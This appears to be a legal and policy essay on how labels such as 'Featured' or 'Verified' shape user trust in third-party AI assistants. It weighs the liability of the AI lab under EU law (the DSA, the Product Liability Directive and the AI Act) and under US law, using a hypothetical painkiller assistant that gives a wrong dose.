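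People's habits before installing an app fit this mixture of trust and uncertainty. In the same survey, 55% said they read customer reviews first, 32% said they checked how the app would use their data, and 22% said they did nothing. Customer reviews of a medical assistant have the same weakness as satisfaction scores.

App stores' own messages may encourage people to expect checks. Furnell (2021), in *Literature review on security and privacy policies in apps and app stores*, quotes Apple as saying of its App Store, "It's our store. And we take responsibility for everything on it". The Android store Aptoide gives a "Trusted App" badge to apps that pass its malware scan. Huawei's store shows which checks an app has passed, but Furnell found no clear explanation of what those checks involve.

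He also asks why Aptoide would carry apps that hadn't passed its scan. An assistant storefront that marked only some assistants as checked would face the same question. Users who noticed the difference might trust the unmarked assistants less, which would help them if the lab had checked the unmarked ones less carefully.

### Verified marks and credibility

Official-looking marks don't always make people more trusting. Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues (2019) tested whether people confuse a verified identity with a reliable message in *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* At the time, Twitter's blue tick meant only that the company had confirmed who owned an account.

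The researchers ran one study with 748 people and then a larger one with 2,041 to check the result. In the larger study, each person saw one invented tweet, such as a restaurant review or a warning about coffee and heart disease. The account had a tick, the words "Verified account" or no mark. Participants said whether the tweet would make them more or less likely to act, for example by eating at the restaurant.

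The tick made almost no difference to whether people found the tweet credible. The researchers counted 53.1% of those who saw the tick as finding it credible, compared with 53.8% of those who saw the words and 51.2% of those who saw neither. Chance could easily produce gaps this small. When asked to define a verified account in their own words, 74.3% of participants correctly described a check of identity, and only 5.9% said that such accounts were more trustworthy sources.

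Many people may not have noticed the mark. When shown two versions of the tweet and asked which they had seen, 57.1% chose correctly with at least some confidence, and some of them were presumably guessing. The figure was higher for the written label (63%) than for the tick (52.9%), possibly because the label was unfamiliar. Only 1.4% mentioned the mark or its absence when explaining their decision, while 70.7% mentioned the tweet's content.

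People seem to rely more on a mark when they have to choose between two sources. In *I can say I’m John Travolta…but I’m not John Travolta*, Powers, Gravel and colleagues (2024) showed 1,600 US adults pairs of contradictory posts. In one pair, two police accounts disagreed about whether a bomb threat was real. The researchers randomly varied which account had the verified mark. Of the participants, 43.9% thought the verified account was more likely to be right, 24.1% favoured the unverified one, and the rest thought either could be right.

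That doesn't necessarily contradict Vaidya and colleagues. Someone reading a single restaurant review can judge it by its content, but someone reading two conflicting police announcements has little else to judge them by, so it makes sense to prefer the account whose identity a platform has checked. Choosing an assistant from a storefront is more like comparing the police announcements, because several painkiller assistants may have similar descriptions and most users can't tell which one gives accurate doses.

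When Powers and colleagues ran their survey, Twitter had stopped requiring government ID and was selling its verification mark to anyone with a working phone number, while Facebook still checked ID. Participants trusted verified posts about equally on both platforms. Their answers changed only after the researchers described a specific policy. Those who read that the platform verified only well-known accounts, or that it required government ID, were more likely to believe the verified post.

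People don't seem to think much about the rules behind a mark unless someone shows them those rules. A lab might therefore loosen its standards for featuring assistants and keep the trust its stricter standards had earned, or it might test featured assistants more thoroughly and gain no extra trust because users never learn about the tests.

People can misread a mark even after it has been explained to them. In *Virtual lab coats*, participants read an explanation of different source marks and still confused the authenticity of a source with the credibility of its message. They also gave more credence to people with a verified credential, such as a job or employer, even when the credential had nothing to do with the subject of the post. Users could similarly give more credence to an assistant's medical advice because its builder has a verified business name.

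People could therefore read too little or too much into the "OpenAI Verified" badge. Those who have learned from social media that "verified" refers to identity might not realise that the badge reflects a quality review. Others might take it as proof that every answer is safe, which is more than OpenAI claims.

OpenAI's caution on a help page probably does little to correct either mistake. In research on a marketplace's seller badge, fewer than 1% of buyers looked at the detailed ratings on sellers' profile pages, according to an interview in the American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026). The marketplace had more success when it built that information into the badge.

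### Mistaking an outsider's work for the store owner's

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, is the closest parallel to a chat window. Outside developers can add functions, which Amazon calls skills, and by 2019 they had built more than 47,000. A skill's developer decides what it says and may run it on the developer's own servers. But Alexa normally spoke in the same voice for outside skills as for Amazon's own functions, and its lights didn't change when a user moved from one to the other.

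In *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?*, Major, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied whether people could tell the difference. They surveyed 103 students at a US university and 134 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About half of the 237 participants owned an Alexa device.

When the researchers first asked whether Amazon programs everything Alexa says, 62.4% of participants wrongly said yes, including 68.9% of the device owners. The participants then watched a video in which a bedtime-story skill, built by the researchers, asked for a user's name. Of the participants, 41.4% thought that only Amazon had learned the name, when the skill's developer had too. In written explanations, only a quarter showed that they understood developers could receive such information directly.

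Next, in a stricter test, the researchers explained that some skills come from Amazon and others from outside developers, and used attention checks to exclude people who hadn't understood. Participants then watched five recorded conversations and said who they thought had made the skill in each.

Most (79.7%) recognised that the skill for the quiz show *Jeopardy!* came from outside Amazon. Only 33.3% recognised this about a skill that gave baseball scores, and only 3.0% about one that offered to turn on parental controls.

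The researchers designed the parental controls skill to pass for a built-in function. Amazon's devices did have parental controls, though users couldn't change them by voice, so it was natural to assume the skill was Amazon's. The result shows how easily a dishonest developer could fool people. The baseball skill, which two-thirds of participants also got wrong, is a better guide to what happens when a developer isn't trying to deceive anyone.

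The students were just as easily fooled by fake system messages. One of the researchers' skills announced that the device had lost its Wi-Fi connection and told the user to hold down a button, which would have reset the device. Of the students, 88.6% thought this was a real Alexa message. Some explained that the message made sense because Alexa needs Wi-Fi, one wrote "It sounds official?", and others said it sounded like something Alexa would say.

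The researchers suggest that the *Jeopardy!* skill may have been easier to identify because listeners heard the show's host, Alex Trebek, instead of Alexa's usual voice. They recommend different voices, lights or a chime for outside skills. But *Jeopardy!* is also a famous television programme that few people would attribute to Amazon, so the survey can't show whether participants recognised the voice or the brand.

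Regular use didn't seem to teach people to tell the difference. Among people who had owned an Alexa device for at least a year and used it several times a day, 22.0% correctly identified the baseball skill as an outsider's, compared with 33.3% of all participants. Major and colleagues emphasize this pattern, which appears in several of their questions. But only 41 participants were frequent users, so the 22.0% is nine people, and the baseball gap on its own could easily be chance.

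The survey has other limits as a guide to assistant storefronts. Participants watched someone else's conversations with skills they hadn't chosen themselves. A man who opens the painkiller assistant from a page that names its publisher knows more than they did, and a chat window, unlike a speaker, can keep that name on the screen. Students and Mechanical Turk workers also tend to know more about technology than most people, so the general public might do worse.

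The comparison fits best when ChatGPT suggests a plugin in the middle of a conversation, because the user hasn't chosen a builder. If the plugin's results are then presented in the same style as ChatGPT's own answers, the user has to notice a name or logo to know that another company is involved. An explanation at sign-up may not be enough, since the Alexa participants made these mistakes minutes after reading one.

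Unlike the Alexa users who credited Amazon with the baseball skill, people who attribute a custom GPT to OpenAI are partly right, because OpenAI's model generates the answers. They are wrong only if they assume OpenAI also supplied the instructions and files. Researchers who asked only "who made this assistant?" could not tell whether users had made that mistake.

None of the skills in the survey carried a featured label. Participants attributed them to Amazon because of how they sounded and what they did. The survey is evidence of confusion about third-party functions in general, and it does not show whether a lab makes that confusion worse by featuring an assistant.

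### An experiment on featured assistants

No published study appears to have tested what people think when a lab features an assistant. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) reviews earlier research on custom GPTs, which mostly measures the store, audits GPTs in bulk or examines risks on the builder's side. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) compares how easily GPTs can be attacked across categories and levels of popularity, and the 782-GPT study also tested the assistants themselves. Neither study measured how users see them.

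An experiment could fill this gap by changing only an assistant's label. Each participant would see a mock storefront with several health assistants. One of them would carry the label "Featured", "Popular" or "Reviewed for safety", or no label, chosen at random for each participant. Its name, description, builder and position would stay the same.

Everyone would then use that assistant. If participants could choose, those who opened the version marked "Reviewed for safety" might be more cautious than those who opened the "Popular" one, so the groups would not be comparable. Participants would work out a dose of a made-up medicine for an imaginary patient. The assistant would give a dose above the safe limit, and a leaflet with the correct limit would be one click away. The researchers would record who passed on the wrong dose and who opened the leaflet first.

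Questions about belief would come afterwards, starting with an open one such as "Why do you think this assistant was on the page?" Participants would then rate how likely it was that many people used the assistant, that it was good, that someone had tested it for safety and that the lab had made it. For the last of these, separate questions would cover who wrote the answer and who supplied the instructions. The open question would come first because a list of possible meanings can suggest ideas that participants didn't already have. In the Twitter study, almost nobody mentioned the verified mark until the researchers drew attention to it, and then 45.4% did.

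If people who saw "Featured" were as likely to believe an assistant had been tested for safety as those who saw "Reviewed for safety", and much more likely than those who saw no label, featuring would itself suggest a check. If their answers were closer to those of the "Popular" group, a lab could fairly say that users understand featuring as a sign of popularity. If most people believed in a safety test even without a label, that belief would come mainly from the storefront as a whole.

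The label might also change participants' beliefs but not their behaviour. Participants could say that a featured assistant had probably passed a safety test and still open the leaflet just as often. That would weaken the argument that the label led them to rely on a wrong dose.

The experiment would need about 390 people per label, or roughly 1,560 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% in the share of people who pass on the wrong dose. If only half of them noticed the label, it would have to change the behaviour of those who did by 20 points to produce that 10-point difference. The researchers should therefore ask people at the end which label they remember seeing.

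Researchers could measure the effect of prominence with a separate group, who would choose freely from a page without labels. The assistant would appear at the top for half of them and near the bottom for the rest. Any difference in how often the two halves opened it would come from position alone.

A lab could run part of this experiment on its real storefront. It would hide the "Featured" label from a random half of users, as the freelance marketplace did with its badge, and ask a sample of both groups what they believed about the assistant. It should leave out the deliberately wrong dose and put "Reviewed for safety" only on assistants that had passed a safety review.

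## When a third party's assistant appears to be the lab's own

A user may think the lab's staff tested the painkiller assistant, or that the lab built it. Courts apply different rules to these two mistakes.

Apparent ownership means the user takes the lab to be the assistant's supplier, the company that made it or offers it in its own name. Approval means the user knows someone else supplies the assistant but thinks the lab vouches for it. A pharmacy appears to be the supplier when it sells paracetamol in a box with its own name on it, and appears to approve when it puts a "recommended by our pharmacists" sticker on another company's box. If the tablets are faulty, a customer who bought the pharmacy-branded box complains that the pharmacy sold bad tablets, while a customer who relied on the sticker complains that it recommended them carelessly.

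A "Featured" label on its own suggests approval rather than ownership, because a company has little reason to pick favourites unless other people made some of the assistants. The label can still add to the impression that an assistant is the company's own if the page doesn't show who made it.

Because the lab's own model writes the answers, these rules matter most for what the builder adds to an assistant, such as the wrong figure in the publisher's table. A lab that counts as the supplier of the whole assistant can't defend itself by saying that the publisher provided the figure.

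### What an average consumer would believe under the DSA

Article 6(3) of the DSA applies to online platforms that let consumers conclude distance contracts with traders. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, describes it as an exception to the hosting exemption. A platform loses the exemption if its presentation would lead an average consumer to believe that the platform itself, or someone under its authority or control, provided the information, product or service.

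Recital 24, in the Council of the European Union's text of the law, gives three examples of how a platform can appear to be the provider of a trader's product. It might fail to show the trader's identity clearly, withhold it until after the purchase, or market the product in its own name. The test in Article 6(3) is objective and depends on what a consumer would conclude from the screen, so a platform can fail it by appearing to have knowledge or control "even if that may in reality not be the case". The active-role test depends instead on what the lab did. A lab that ranks assistants only by number of users might therefore remain a neutral host and still lose protection because its page hides the builders' names.

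Article 6(3)'s reference to contracts limits its reach. OpenAI allows plugins to sell only physical goods and normally requires them to send buyers to the builder's own website to pay. A grocery plugin fits the rule more easily than an assistant that answers questions about painkillers for free. The free assistant may still be covered, because EU consumer law treats some digital services as contracts when people provide personal data instead of money.

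The exception also covers only liability under consumer protection law.

### The garage that didn't mention the owner

EU sales law can go further and treat an intermediary as the seller. Sabrina Wathelet bought a used car from a Belgian garage, and the engine failed within months. When she refused to pay for the repair, the garage told her it had sold the car on behalf of a private owner. That mattered because EU consumer guarantees apply only to professional sellers.

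In November 2016 the CJEU held that "seller" includes a trader who acts for a private individual without telling the consumer, as Lexgo's *ECJ expands concept of seller under Consumer Sales Directive* reports. Osborne Clarke adds that it makes no difference whether the intermediary was paid. The national court had to decide whether the garage had properly told the buyer, Wathelet, that it was selling the car for a private owner. It could consider how the garage had presented the car and how involved it had been in the sale.

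The closest parallel in a storefront is an assistant made by a hobbyist. If a lab charged for the assistant and didn't reveal that a private person had made it, a buyer could argue that the lab was the seller. The argument is weaker when the builder is a business, because the buyer then has consumer rights against the builder. Different directives now govern sales and digital services, so a court would also have to decide whether the same reasoning applies. Even then, the usual remedies are a repair, a replacement or money off the price, which would do little for a man with a damaged liver.

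### What Amazon's pages led shoppers to think

The CJEU looked more closely at presentation in *Christian Louboutin v Amazon Europe Core Sàrl* (2022). Christian Louboutin, whose shoes have trademarked red soles, sued Amazon because outside sellers were advertising red-soled shoes on its site without his consent. The question was whether Amazon itself was using the trademark or only the sellers were.

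Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who later advised the court on *Coyote System*, thought that Amazon wasn't using the outside sellers' signs. According to the CJEU's summary of his opinion, the advertisements always specified whether Amazon or an outside seller was selling the goods, so a reasonably observant user wouldn't take the sellers' signs as part of Amazon's own communication, even when both kinds of advertisement appeared side by side.

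The judges didn't treat that disclosure as decisive. They held that Amazon could be using the trademark if a well-informed and reasonably observant user might have the impression that Amazon was selling the shoes in its own name. They named three relevant facts:

- Amazon presented its own offers and other sellers' offers in the same way.
- It put its logo on all of them.
- It provided services such as storing and shipping the sellers' goods.

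The court added that labels such as "bestsellers" or "most popular" would probably strengthen the impression that other sellers' goods are Amazon's own if Amazon applied them without distinguishing the two. This is the court's clearest statement on how featuring relates to apparent ownership. A popularity label adds to an impression that a uniform layout has already created, but doesn't create it alone.

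The judges distinguished *L'Oréal v eBay* because eBay ran only a marketplace, while Amazon also sold its own goods on its site. An assistant storefront inside a chatbot is more like Amazon's site, because the lab's own functions and the builders' assistants appear in one product. OpenAI's rules may make the two harder to tell apart. They require plugins to do things that ChatGPT doesn't already do, so a user may mistake a new plugin for a new ChatGPT feature.

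*Louboutin* is a trademark case, and the judges left it to the Luxembourg and Belgian courts to decide what Amazon's users would have thought. A court applying Article 6(3) doesn't have to use the same factors, but it would probably find them useful, since both tests depend on what an ordinary user would infer from the presentation as a whole.

National courts don't always distinguish between owning an offer and approving it. *EU: increasing liability of online marketplaces for trademark infringement* (Sztoldman, 2025) describes French rulings that held platforms liable partly because they had guaranteed "100% authenticity". The guarantee approved someone else's goods, but the courts treated it as evidence that the platform had made the offer its own.

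### The new Product Liability Directive

Unlike these rules, product liability law directly compensates people for injuries, and the EU is about to extend it to software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm that defective products cause, whether or not they were careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December.

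An assistant's publication date matters because labs are replacing one format with another. A custom GPT from 2024 stays under the old rules, while a plugin first published in January 2027 comes under the new ones.

The Directive defines software as a product, and its recitals include software used through the cloud but exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book. A lab could argue that the publisher's table is information and that the man's complaint resembles that of the Austrian newspaper reader who followed the horseradish advice. The man could reply that he used a program that worked out a dose for him and that the program was unsafe. No court has yet decided how to classify an assistant under the new rules.

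Article 8(4) applies to online platforms that meet the conditions of Article 6(3) of the DSA, so it uses the same test of what an average consumer would believe. The injured person must first ask the platform to identify a responsible company in the EU, such as the manufacturer or importer, or the platform's own supplier. The platform is liable only if it doesn't do so within a month. If the health publisher is a French company, the lab can avoid this liability by giving the man the publisher's name. That is harder if the builder is outside the EU and nobody in the EU represents it.

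Article 8(4) may not be a lab's main risk, because it covers only platforms that have no other role in supplying the product. An app store can fit that description, but a lab also supplies the model, which could make it a component manufacturer. It could also be a distributor, because it makes the assistant available to users. A distributor has the same duty to identify someone within one month, however it presents the product.

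A greater risk comes from the definition of a manufacturer, which includes anyone who "presents themselves as its manufacturer" by putting their name or trademark on a product. In *Fennia v Philips* (2022), which concerned the same wording in the old directive, a Philips subsidiary had made a coffee machine that caught fire in Finland. The machine carried both the Philips and Saeco brands, and its safety label gave the Saeco name and an Italian address. The CJEU held that putting its trademark on the machine was enough to make Philips liable as a producer, even though it hadn't presented itself as the maker in any other way.

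The painkiller example shows how much this definition could change:

- **The base model makes the error.** The lab may be liable as the maker of a defective component, whatever name is on the assistant.
- **The publisher's table contains the error.** A component maker can argue that nothing was wrong with its component, or that the defect came from the design of the finished product. If the lab counts as the manufacturer of the whole assistant, neither argument helps, and its liability to the man isn't reduced because the publisher also made a mistake.
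- **The publisher's server changes after review.** A manufacturer can normally avoid liability for a defect that arose later, but not if the defect comes from software within its control. Control includes changes by others that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". OpenAI's rules let builders change live results without resubmitting a plugin, which a court could treat as consent.

The lab could still seek a contribution from the publisher afterwards, but the Directive forbids it from using its terms of service to exclude its liability to the man.

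Member states had to put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Slovakia has since passed its law, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which in late November still listed Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Poland and Romania as unfinished. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, press release, 2026), and the new rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026).

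A directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until a member state has put it into national law, so delay affects injured people. Some may be able to rely on the new rules later. Wolf Theiss notes that Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively if its parliament passes it after the deadline.

### The apparent-manufacturer rule in the United States

US law has a similar rule for products. Under section 400 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US injury law, a company that puts out another firm's product as its own is liable as though it were the manufacturer. Most states follow some version of this rule. It doesn't apply to a shop whose only visible role is to sell the product.

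According to the official commentary, a company can't avoid the rule just by adding words such as "made for" or describing itself as a distributor, particularly if the label doesn't clearly identify the real maker.

Washington's highest court took a broad view in *Rublee v. Carrier Corp.* (2018). A shipyard worker had died of an asbestos disease after working near insulation made by Quigley, a subsidiary of the drug company Pfizer. The packaging carried both Pfizer's logo and Quigley's name. The court held that a jury should decide whether ordinary consumers would have inferred from Pfizer's representations that it was the manufacturer.

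The man would still have to show that the assistant is a product and that his complaint isn't only about information. If he did, a page headed with the lab's name and logo would help his case far more than a place in a list of featured assistants, since a shop can recommend a product without appearing to have made it.

### Who sells what Amazon delivers

US courts have disagreed about whether Amazon is liable for defective goods from outside sellers. All five leading cases began with a serious injury or a fire, and the main dispute was whether controlling a sale can make a company a seller.

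| Case | What happened | Result for Amazon | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***Oberdorf*** (Third Circuit, 2019) | A dog leash recoiled and blinded a woman in one eye | A seller under Pennsylvania law, but the full court later set the ruling aside | Control over sellers, and nobody else to sue |
| ***Bolger*** (California, 2020) | A replacement laptop battery exploded | Could be strictly liable | Amazon stored, sold and shipped the battery |
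| ***Loomis*** (California, 2021) | A hoverboard caught fire | Could be strictly liable | Amazon's role in the sale, though the seller shipped the board |
| ***Erie*** (Fourth Circuit, 2019) | A headlamp's batteries burned down a house | Not a seller under Maryland law | Amazon never owned the headlamp |
| ***McMillan*** (Texas, 2021) | A toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control | Not a seller under Texas law | Amazon never owned the remote |

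In *Oberdorf*, neither the injured woman nor Amazon could find the company that had sold the leash. The judges were concerned that Amazon required sellers to communicate with customers through its site, which let sellers conceal themselves. The way Amazon presented sellers therefore mattered mainly because it had left her with nobody else to sue. The full Third Circuit asked Pennsylvania's highest court to decide whether Amazon was liable, but the parties settled before it answered.

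In *Bolger*, the court stressed that Amazon had placed itself between the seller and the buyer by taking the payment, holding the battery in its warehouse and sending it in Amazon packaging. In *Loomis*, Amazon had never handled the hoverboard, but the court still considered Amazon an important link in the sale because it ran the listing, took the payment and controlled communication between the buyer and the seller.

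Ownership was decisive for the courts in *Erie* and *McMillan*. Amazon had stored and delivered both products, but it never held title to them, and neither its control nor its branding could make up for that. In *Erie*, the order had also named the outside company as the seller.

The ownership test doesn't suit assistants well, because nobody transfers title to a chatbot when a user opens it. Under that test, there might be no seller at all. The control test suits assistants much better but is worse for labs, because a lab can switch an assistant off at any time, whereas Amazon can't stop a battery from exploding after delivering it. Featuring the painkiller assistant doesn't give the lab any more control over it, though.

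Amazon is also disputing its status under product safety law. In July 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided that Amazon was a "distributor" of goods it stored and shipped for outside sellers. The case concerned more than 400,000 items, including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound and hairdryers without protection against electric shock. In January 2025 the agency ordered Amazon to notify buyers and offer refunds.

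Amazon sued in March 2025 to overturn the order. It argues that it is a logistics provider, a category that the statute limits to companies that "solely" receive, hold or transport goods without owning them. The agency answered that Amazon does much more than that. The statute covers physical consumer goods and probably not chatbots, but a lab that called itself a mere host would face the same objection.

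### Who counts as the provider under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives its main duties to the "provider", and who counts as one depends on whose name or trademark is used. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not users pay.

A lab is the provider of its base model whatever builders do with it. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider of the modified model only if they train it much further. As a guide, this means using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A builder who only writes instructions and uploads a table does no training, so they don't become a provider under this test.

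The assistant is harder to classify, because the Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system built on it. The health publisher could be the provider of a new system if it configured the assistant and offers it under its own name. But it could argue that it has only adjusted ChatGPT, a system OpenAI already provides. That argument seems stronger for a custom GPT that consists of two paragraphs of instructions than for a plugin with its own server and brand, where the publisher seems better described as the provider of a new system.

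The question matters more if the assistant is high-risk, because the Act places its most demanding duties on providers of high-risk systems. Software that recommends doses for individual patients might qualify as a medical device, and many AI medical devices are high-risk. Under Article 25, a builder who gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose becomes the provider of the resulting system. A lab that had clearly prohibited such uses would have less of a duty to help the builder comply.

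Article 25 can also shift responsibility to the lab. Anyone who puts their name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market becomes its provider, although contracts can allocate the work differently. If the lab relaunched the publisher's assistant as "ChatGPT Painkiller Guide", it could take on the provider's duties for a system it hadn't configured. Listing the assistant on the main page under the publisher's name wouldn't have that effect.

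Provider status also affects compensation. The recitals to the Product Liability Directive treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers, so a lab that takes over an assistant's name could become responsible both for meeting the AI Act's requirements and for the man's injury.

### Names, logos and a shared chat window

Showing the builder's name before someone opens the assistant helps the lab under nearly every rule. Recital 24 of the DSA specifically mentions hiding a trader's identity, and the outcome in *Wathelet* depended on what the garage had failed to tell the buyer. A name that users see only after tapping an information icon helps much less. OpenAI already has builders' verified identities, so showing them should be easy.

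The effect of the lab's logo depends on where it appears. At the top of the whole window, it shows which chatbot the person is using. On the assistant's own icon or next to its name, it looks like a maker's mark, and *Fennia* becomes a serious problem. A badge such as "OpenAI Verified" falls between the two, because it puts the lab's name beside the assistant but the word "verified" implies that someone else made it. A court should treat the badge as a sign of approval, although a literal reading of *Fennia* could support the opposite view.

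A shared chat window resembles the uniform presentation in *Louboutin*. Someone who opens the painkiller assistant from a page that names its publisher knows at first who made it, but may return to the conversation an hour later and not remember which assistant is answering.

A third party's assistant looks most like the lab's own when the model calls on it without being asked. Suppose the man installed the publisher's plugin months ago to look up side effects. He now asks ChatGPT about his back, and the model fetches a dose limit of 6 grams from the plugin, converts it into twelve tablets and writes the answer itself. He would reasonably think that ChatGPT had told him the dose. Under Article 6(3), he could argue that the platform presented the figure as its own information. In the United States, he could argue that the lab put out the whole answer as its own. He could make either argument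 even if the lab had never featured the plugin.

A suggestion for a plugin he hasn't installed can be clearer about who supplies it, since the lab has to introduce the plugin before he can use it. The wording "The publisher's painkiller guide can help with this" includes the supplier, while "I can check that for you", followed by a button, leaves it out.

### Whether a "made by" line is enough

Szpunar's opinion in *Louboutin* is the best support for relying on a short credit to identify an assistant's maker. If every advertisement names the seller, a reasonably observant person can read the name. "Reasonably observant" is a legal standard, not an average of survey answers, so a lab doesn't lose just because some people miss the credit. It would also be unfair to hold a lab responsible for every user who ignores a clear name at the top of the screen.

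But the CJEU looked at the whole presentation in *Louboutin*, and the Saeco name didn't protect Philips. Under the commentary to the *Restatement*, vague wording isn't enough when a stronger brand dominates the label. The Alexa survey suggests that a one-time explanation isn't enough either. A credit is therefore most likely to work if users see it before they rely on an answer, if it stays visible while the assistant is answering, and if the lab's own branding doesn't overwhelm it.

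The wording is a separate problem, because "Made by" the health publisher corrects the belief that the lab supplied the table but suggests that the publisher also wrote the answers. A more accurate line would be "Answers by ChatGPT, using instructions and dosage data from" the publisher. The man would then know whose figure he was relying on, and the lab would find it harder to deny its part in the sentence about twelve tablets.

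## Endorsement, and the duty that comes with a promise to check

A man with a bad back can see from a "made by" line who supplied an assistant that answers questions about painkillers, but he may still think the lab that features it is vouching for it. The lab's duty to him depends on whether it praised the assistant, stated that someone had checked it, or took on the job of checking it for users' safety.

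A lab that praises an assistant commits itself to little beyond sincerity. If its staff write "we love this guide" and mean it, they have told the truth even if the guide gives the wrong dose. But "our team tested this guide's dosage answers" is a statement of fact, so the lab needs good grounds for it. A lab that tests dosage answers to protect users may also have to do so with reasonable care, even if it never mentions the tests. A lab can do any of these things without the others, such as putting a "tested" badge on an assistant that nobody had opened, or testing every assistant thoroughly without advertising it.

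### The slippery shoes and the Good Housekeeping seal

The best-known US ruling on what an endorser owes is the California Court of Appeal's *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969). Hearst published *Good Housekeeping*, which began guaranteeing advertised products in the early 20th century and also created a Seal of Approval, according to Strach and Russell's *The Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval*.

In March 1966, a woman named Hanberry bought a pair of imported shoes, wore them on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day, slipped and was severely injured. She had seen the shoes advertised with Good Housekeeping's "Consumers' Guaranty Seal", which also appeared on the shoes and their box. Hearst, the magazine's publisher, told readers in the magazine, "We satisfy ourselves that products advertised in Good Housekeeping are good ones". Hanberry alleged that she had bought the shoes because of the seal,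 that Hearst was paid for its use, and that Hearst had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

The trial judge dismissed her claims against Hearst, but the appeals court revived her claim for negligent misrepresentation, which here meant giving false information without reasonable care. The judges reasoned that the seal implied Hearst had taken reasonable steps to examine the shoes independently, with some expertise, and had found them satisfactory. Hearst had in effect "loaned its reputation" to help sell the shoes, for its own profit, and could foresee that some buyers would trust the magazine more than the shop. It therefore owed those buyers ordinary care in issuing the seal, even though they had no contract with it.

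Hearst argued that calling the shoes "good ones" was only an opinion. The judges answered that Hearst had presented itself as a disinterested examiner with special knowledge, and that such a company can be liable for a careless opinion as well as a careless statement of fact. Hearst also pointed out that the seal promised only a replacement or a refund. The judges held that this promise didn't limit Hearst's liability for a physical injury.

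The judges did not let Hanberry sue for breach of warranty or under strict liability, which makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products even if they took every care. Hearst had never said it tested each pair. At most, it had implied that it had tested samples and approved the general design and materials. Under strict liability, it would have had to pay for harm from a single badly made pair, even if the design was sound. The judges thought only companies that make or supply products should carry that risk. They decided only that Hanberry could sue on other grounds, so Hearst could still argue at trial that everyone knows new soles are slippery.

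The difference between a bad design and a single bad pair of shoes is useful for chatbots, because an assistant can answer the same question differently each time. If the publisher's table gives the dose as 6 grams, most users who ask will get a wrong figure, and a lab that tried a few dosage questions should have noticed. If the model gets the dose wrong once in ten thousand conversations, careful sampling would probably miss it. Under *Hanberry*, a lab that had only endorsed the assistant wouldn't be liable for that one answer. But unlike Hearst, which neither made nor supplied the shoes, the lab does more than endorse, because its model writes the answers.

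### Raters who escaped liability

George Yanase chose a San Diego motel from the Automobile Club of Southern California's *Tourbook*. In January 1984 someone shot him dead in the motel's car park, and his family sued the club. The book called the club's inspectors highly trained and careful, and rated the motel well above the minimum. The California Court of Appeal ruled for the club in *Yanase v. Automobile Club of So. Cal* (1989) because the rating concerned the accommodation. The club had made no claim about crime in the area or the motel's security, so it hadn't misrepresented either. The court called the club's remarks about its inspectors "puffing", and added that negligent misrepresentation requires a positive assertion, not an implied one.

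That last point fits awkwardly with *Hanberry*, where the judges relied on what the seal implied. One way to reconcile the cases is by what each endorsement covered. Grip is part of a shoe's quality, which was at issue in *Hanberry*, while the car park shooting in *Yanase* had little to do with the comfort of the rooms. Giving the correct dose is central to a painkiller assistant's purpose, so a lab that had vouched for the assistant's reliability would struggle to rely on *Yanase* if the dose was wrong. It could rely on the case more easily if the assistant had given the right dose but leaked the man's medical history.

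A magazine that only carries an advertisement is safer still. In the California Court of Appeal's *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), a reader who had developed toxic shock syndrome sued the magazine where she had seen tampons advertised. The court upheld the dismissal of her case and distinguished *Hanberry*, which involved a seal. It was reluctant to make publishers investigate the safety of advertised products. A lab that lists an assistant without comment is in a similar position to *Seventeen*.

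The kind of harm matters too. The law firm Severson describes *Leining v. Foster Poultry Farms*, a 2021 case about an allegedly false certification that chickens had been humanely raised. The plaintiff couldn't use the theory in *Hanberry* because she had suffered no physical injury. A separate rule covers information given for business purposes, but it protects a more limited group of people. Someone who loses savings after following a featured finance assistant would therefore have a harder case than someone who suffers a physical injury, such as liver damage.

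### When reviewing becomes an undertaking

A lab can also take on a duty through its reviews themselves. Many US courts use section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, under which an injured person has to show that:

1. the defendant undertook to provide a service to someone else;
2. the defendant should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect a third person;
3. the defendant failed to use reasonable care;
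4. the third person suffered physical harm as a result; and
5. the carelessness increased the risk, the defendant had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the injured person, or one of those two people relied on the defendant to do the job.

Product certifiers can fall under this rule. In 1967, a federal court in Delaware applied it to Underwriters' Laboratories, which had approved the design of a fire extinguisher that later exploded. The court refused to end the case before trial.

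Suppose the health publisher submits its assistant, and a reviewer at the lab asks it some dosage questions. The lab could say that this isn't a service to the publisher, because it reviews assistants for its own purposes, such as enforcing its rules and protecting its reputation. The man could answer that a check for copied logos mainly protects businesses, but the obvious reason to test maximum doses is to protect the people who will take the tablets. If the lab does the check directly for users, a similar rule in section 323 applies instead.

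To decide whether the reviewer took reasonable care, a court would have to look at the job the lab had taken on. If OpenAI ran its daily metadata scans carelessly and missed a change in a tool's description, an injured user might have a claim. But the scans wouldn't make OpenAI responsible for missing a new figure on the publisher's server. A lab that promised to monitor featured assistants for accuracy would take on a much larger job.

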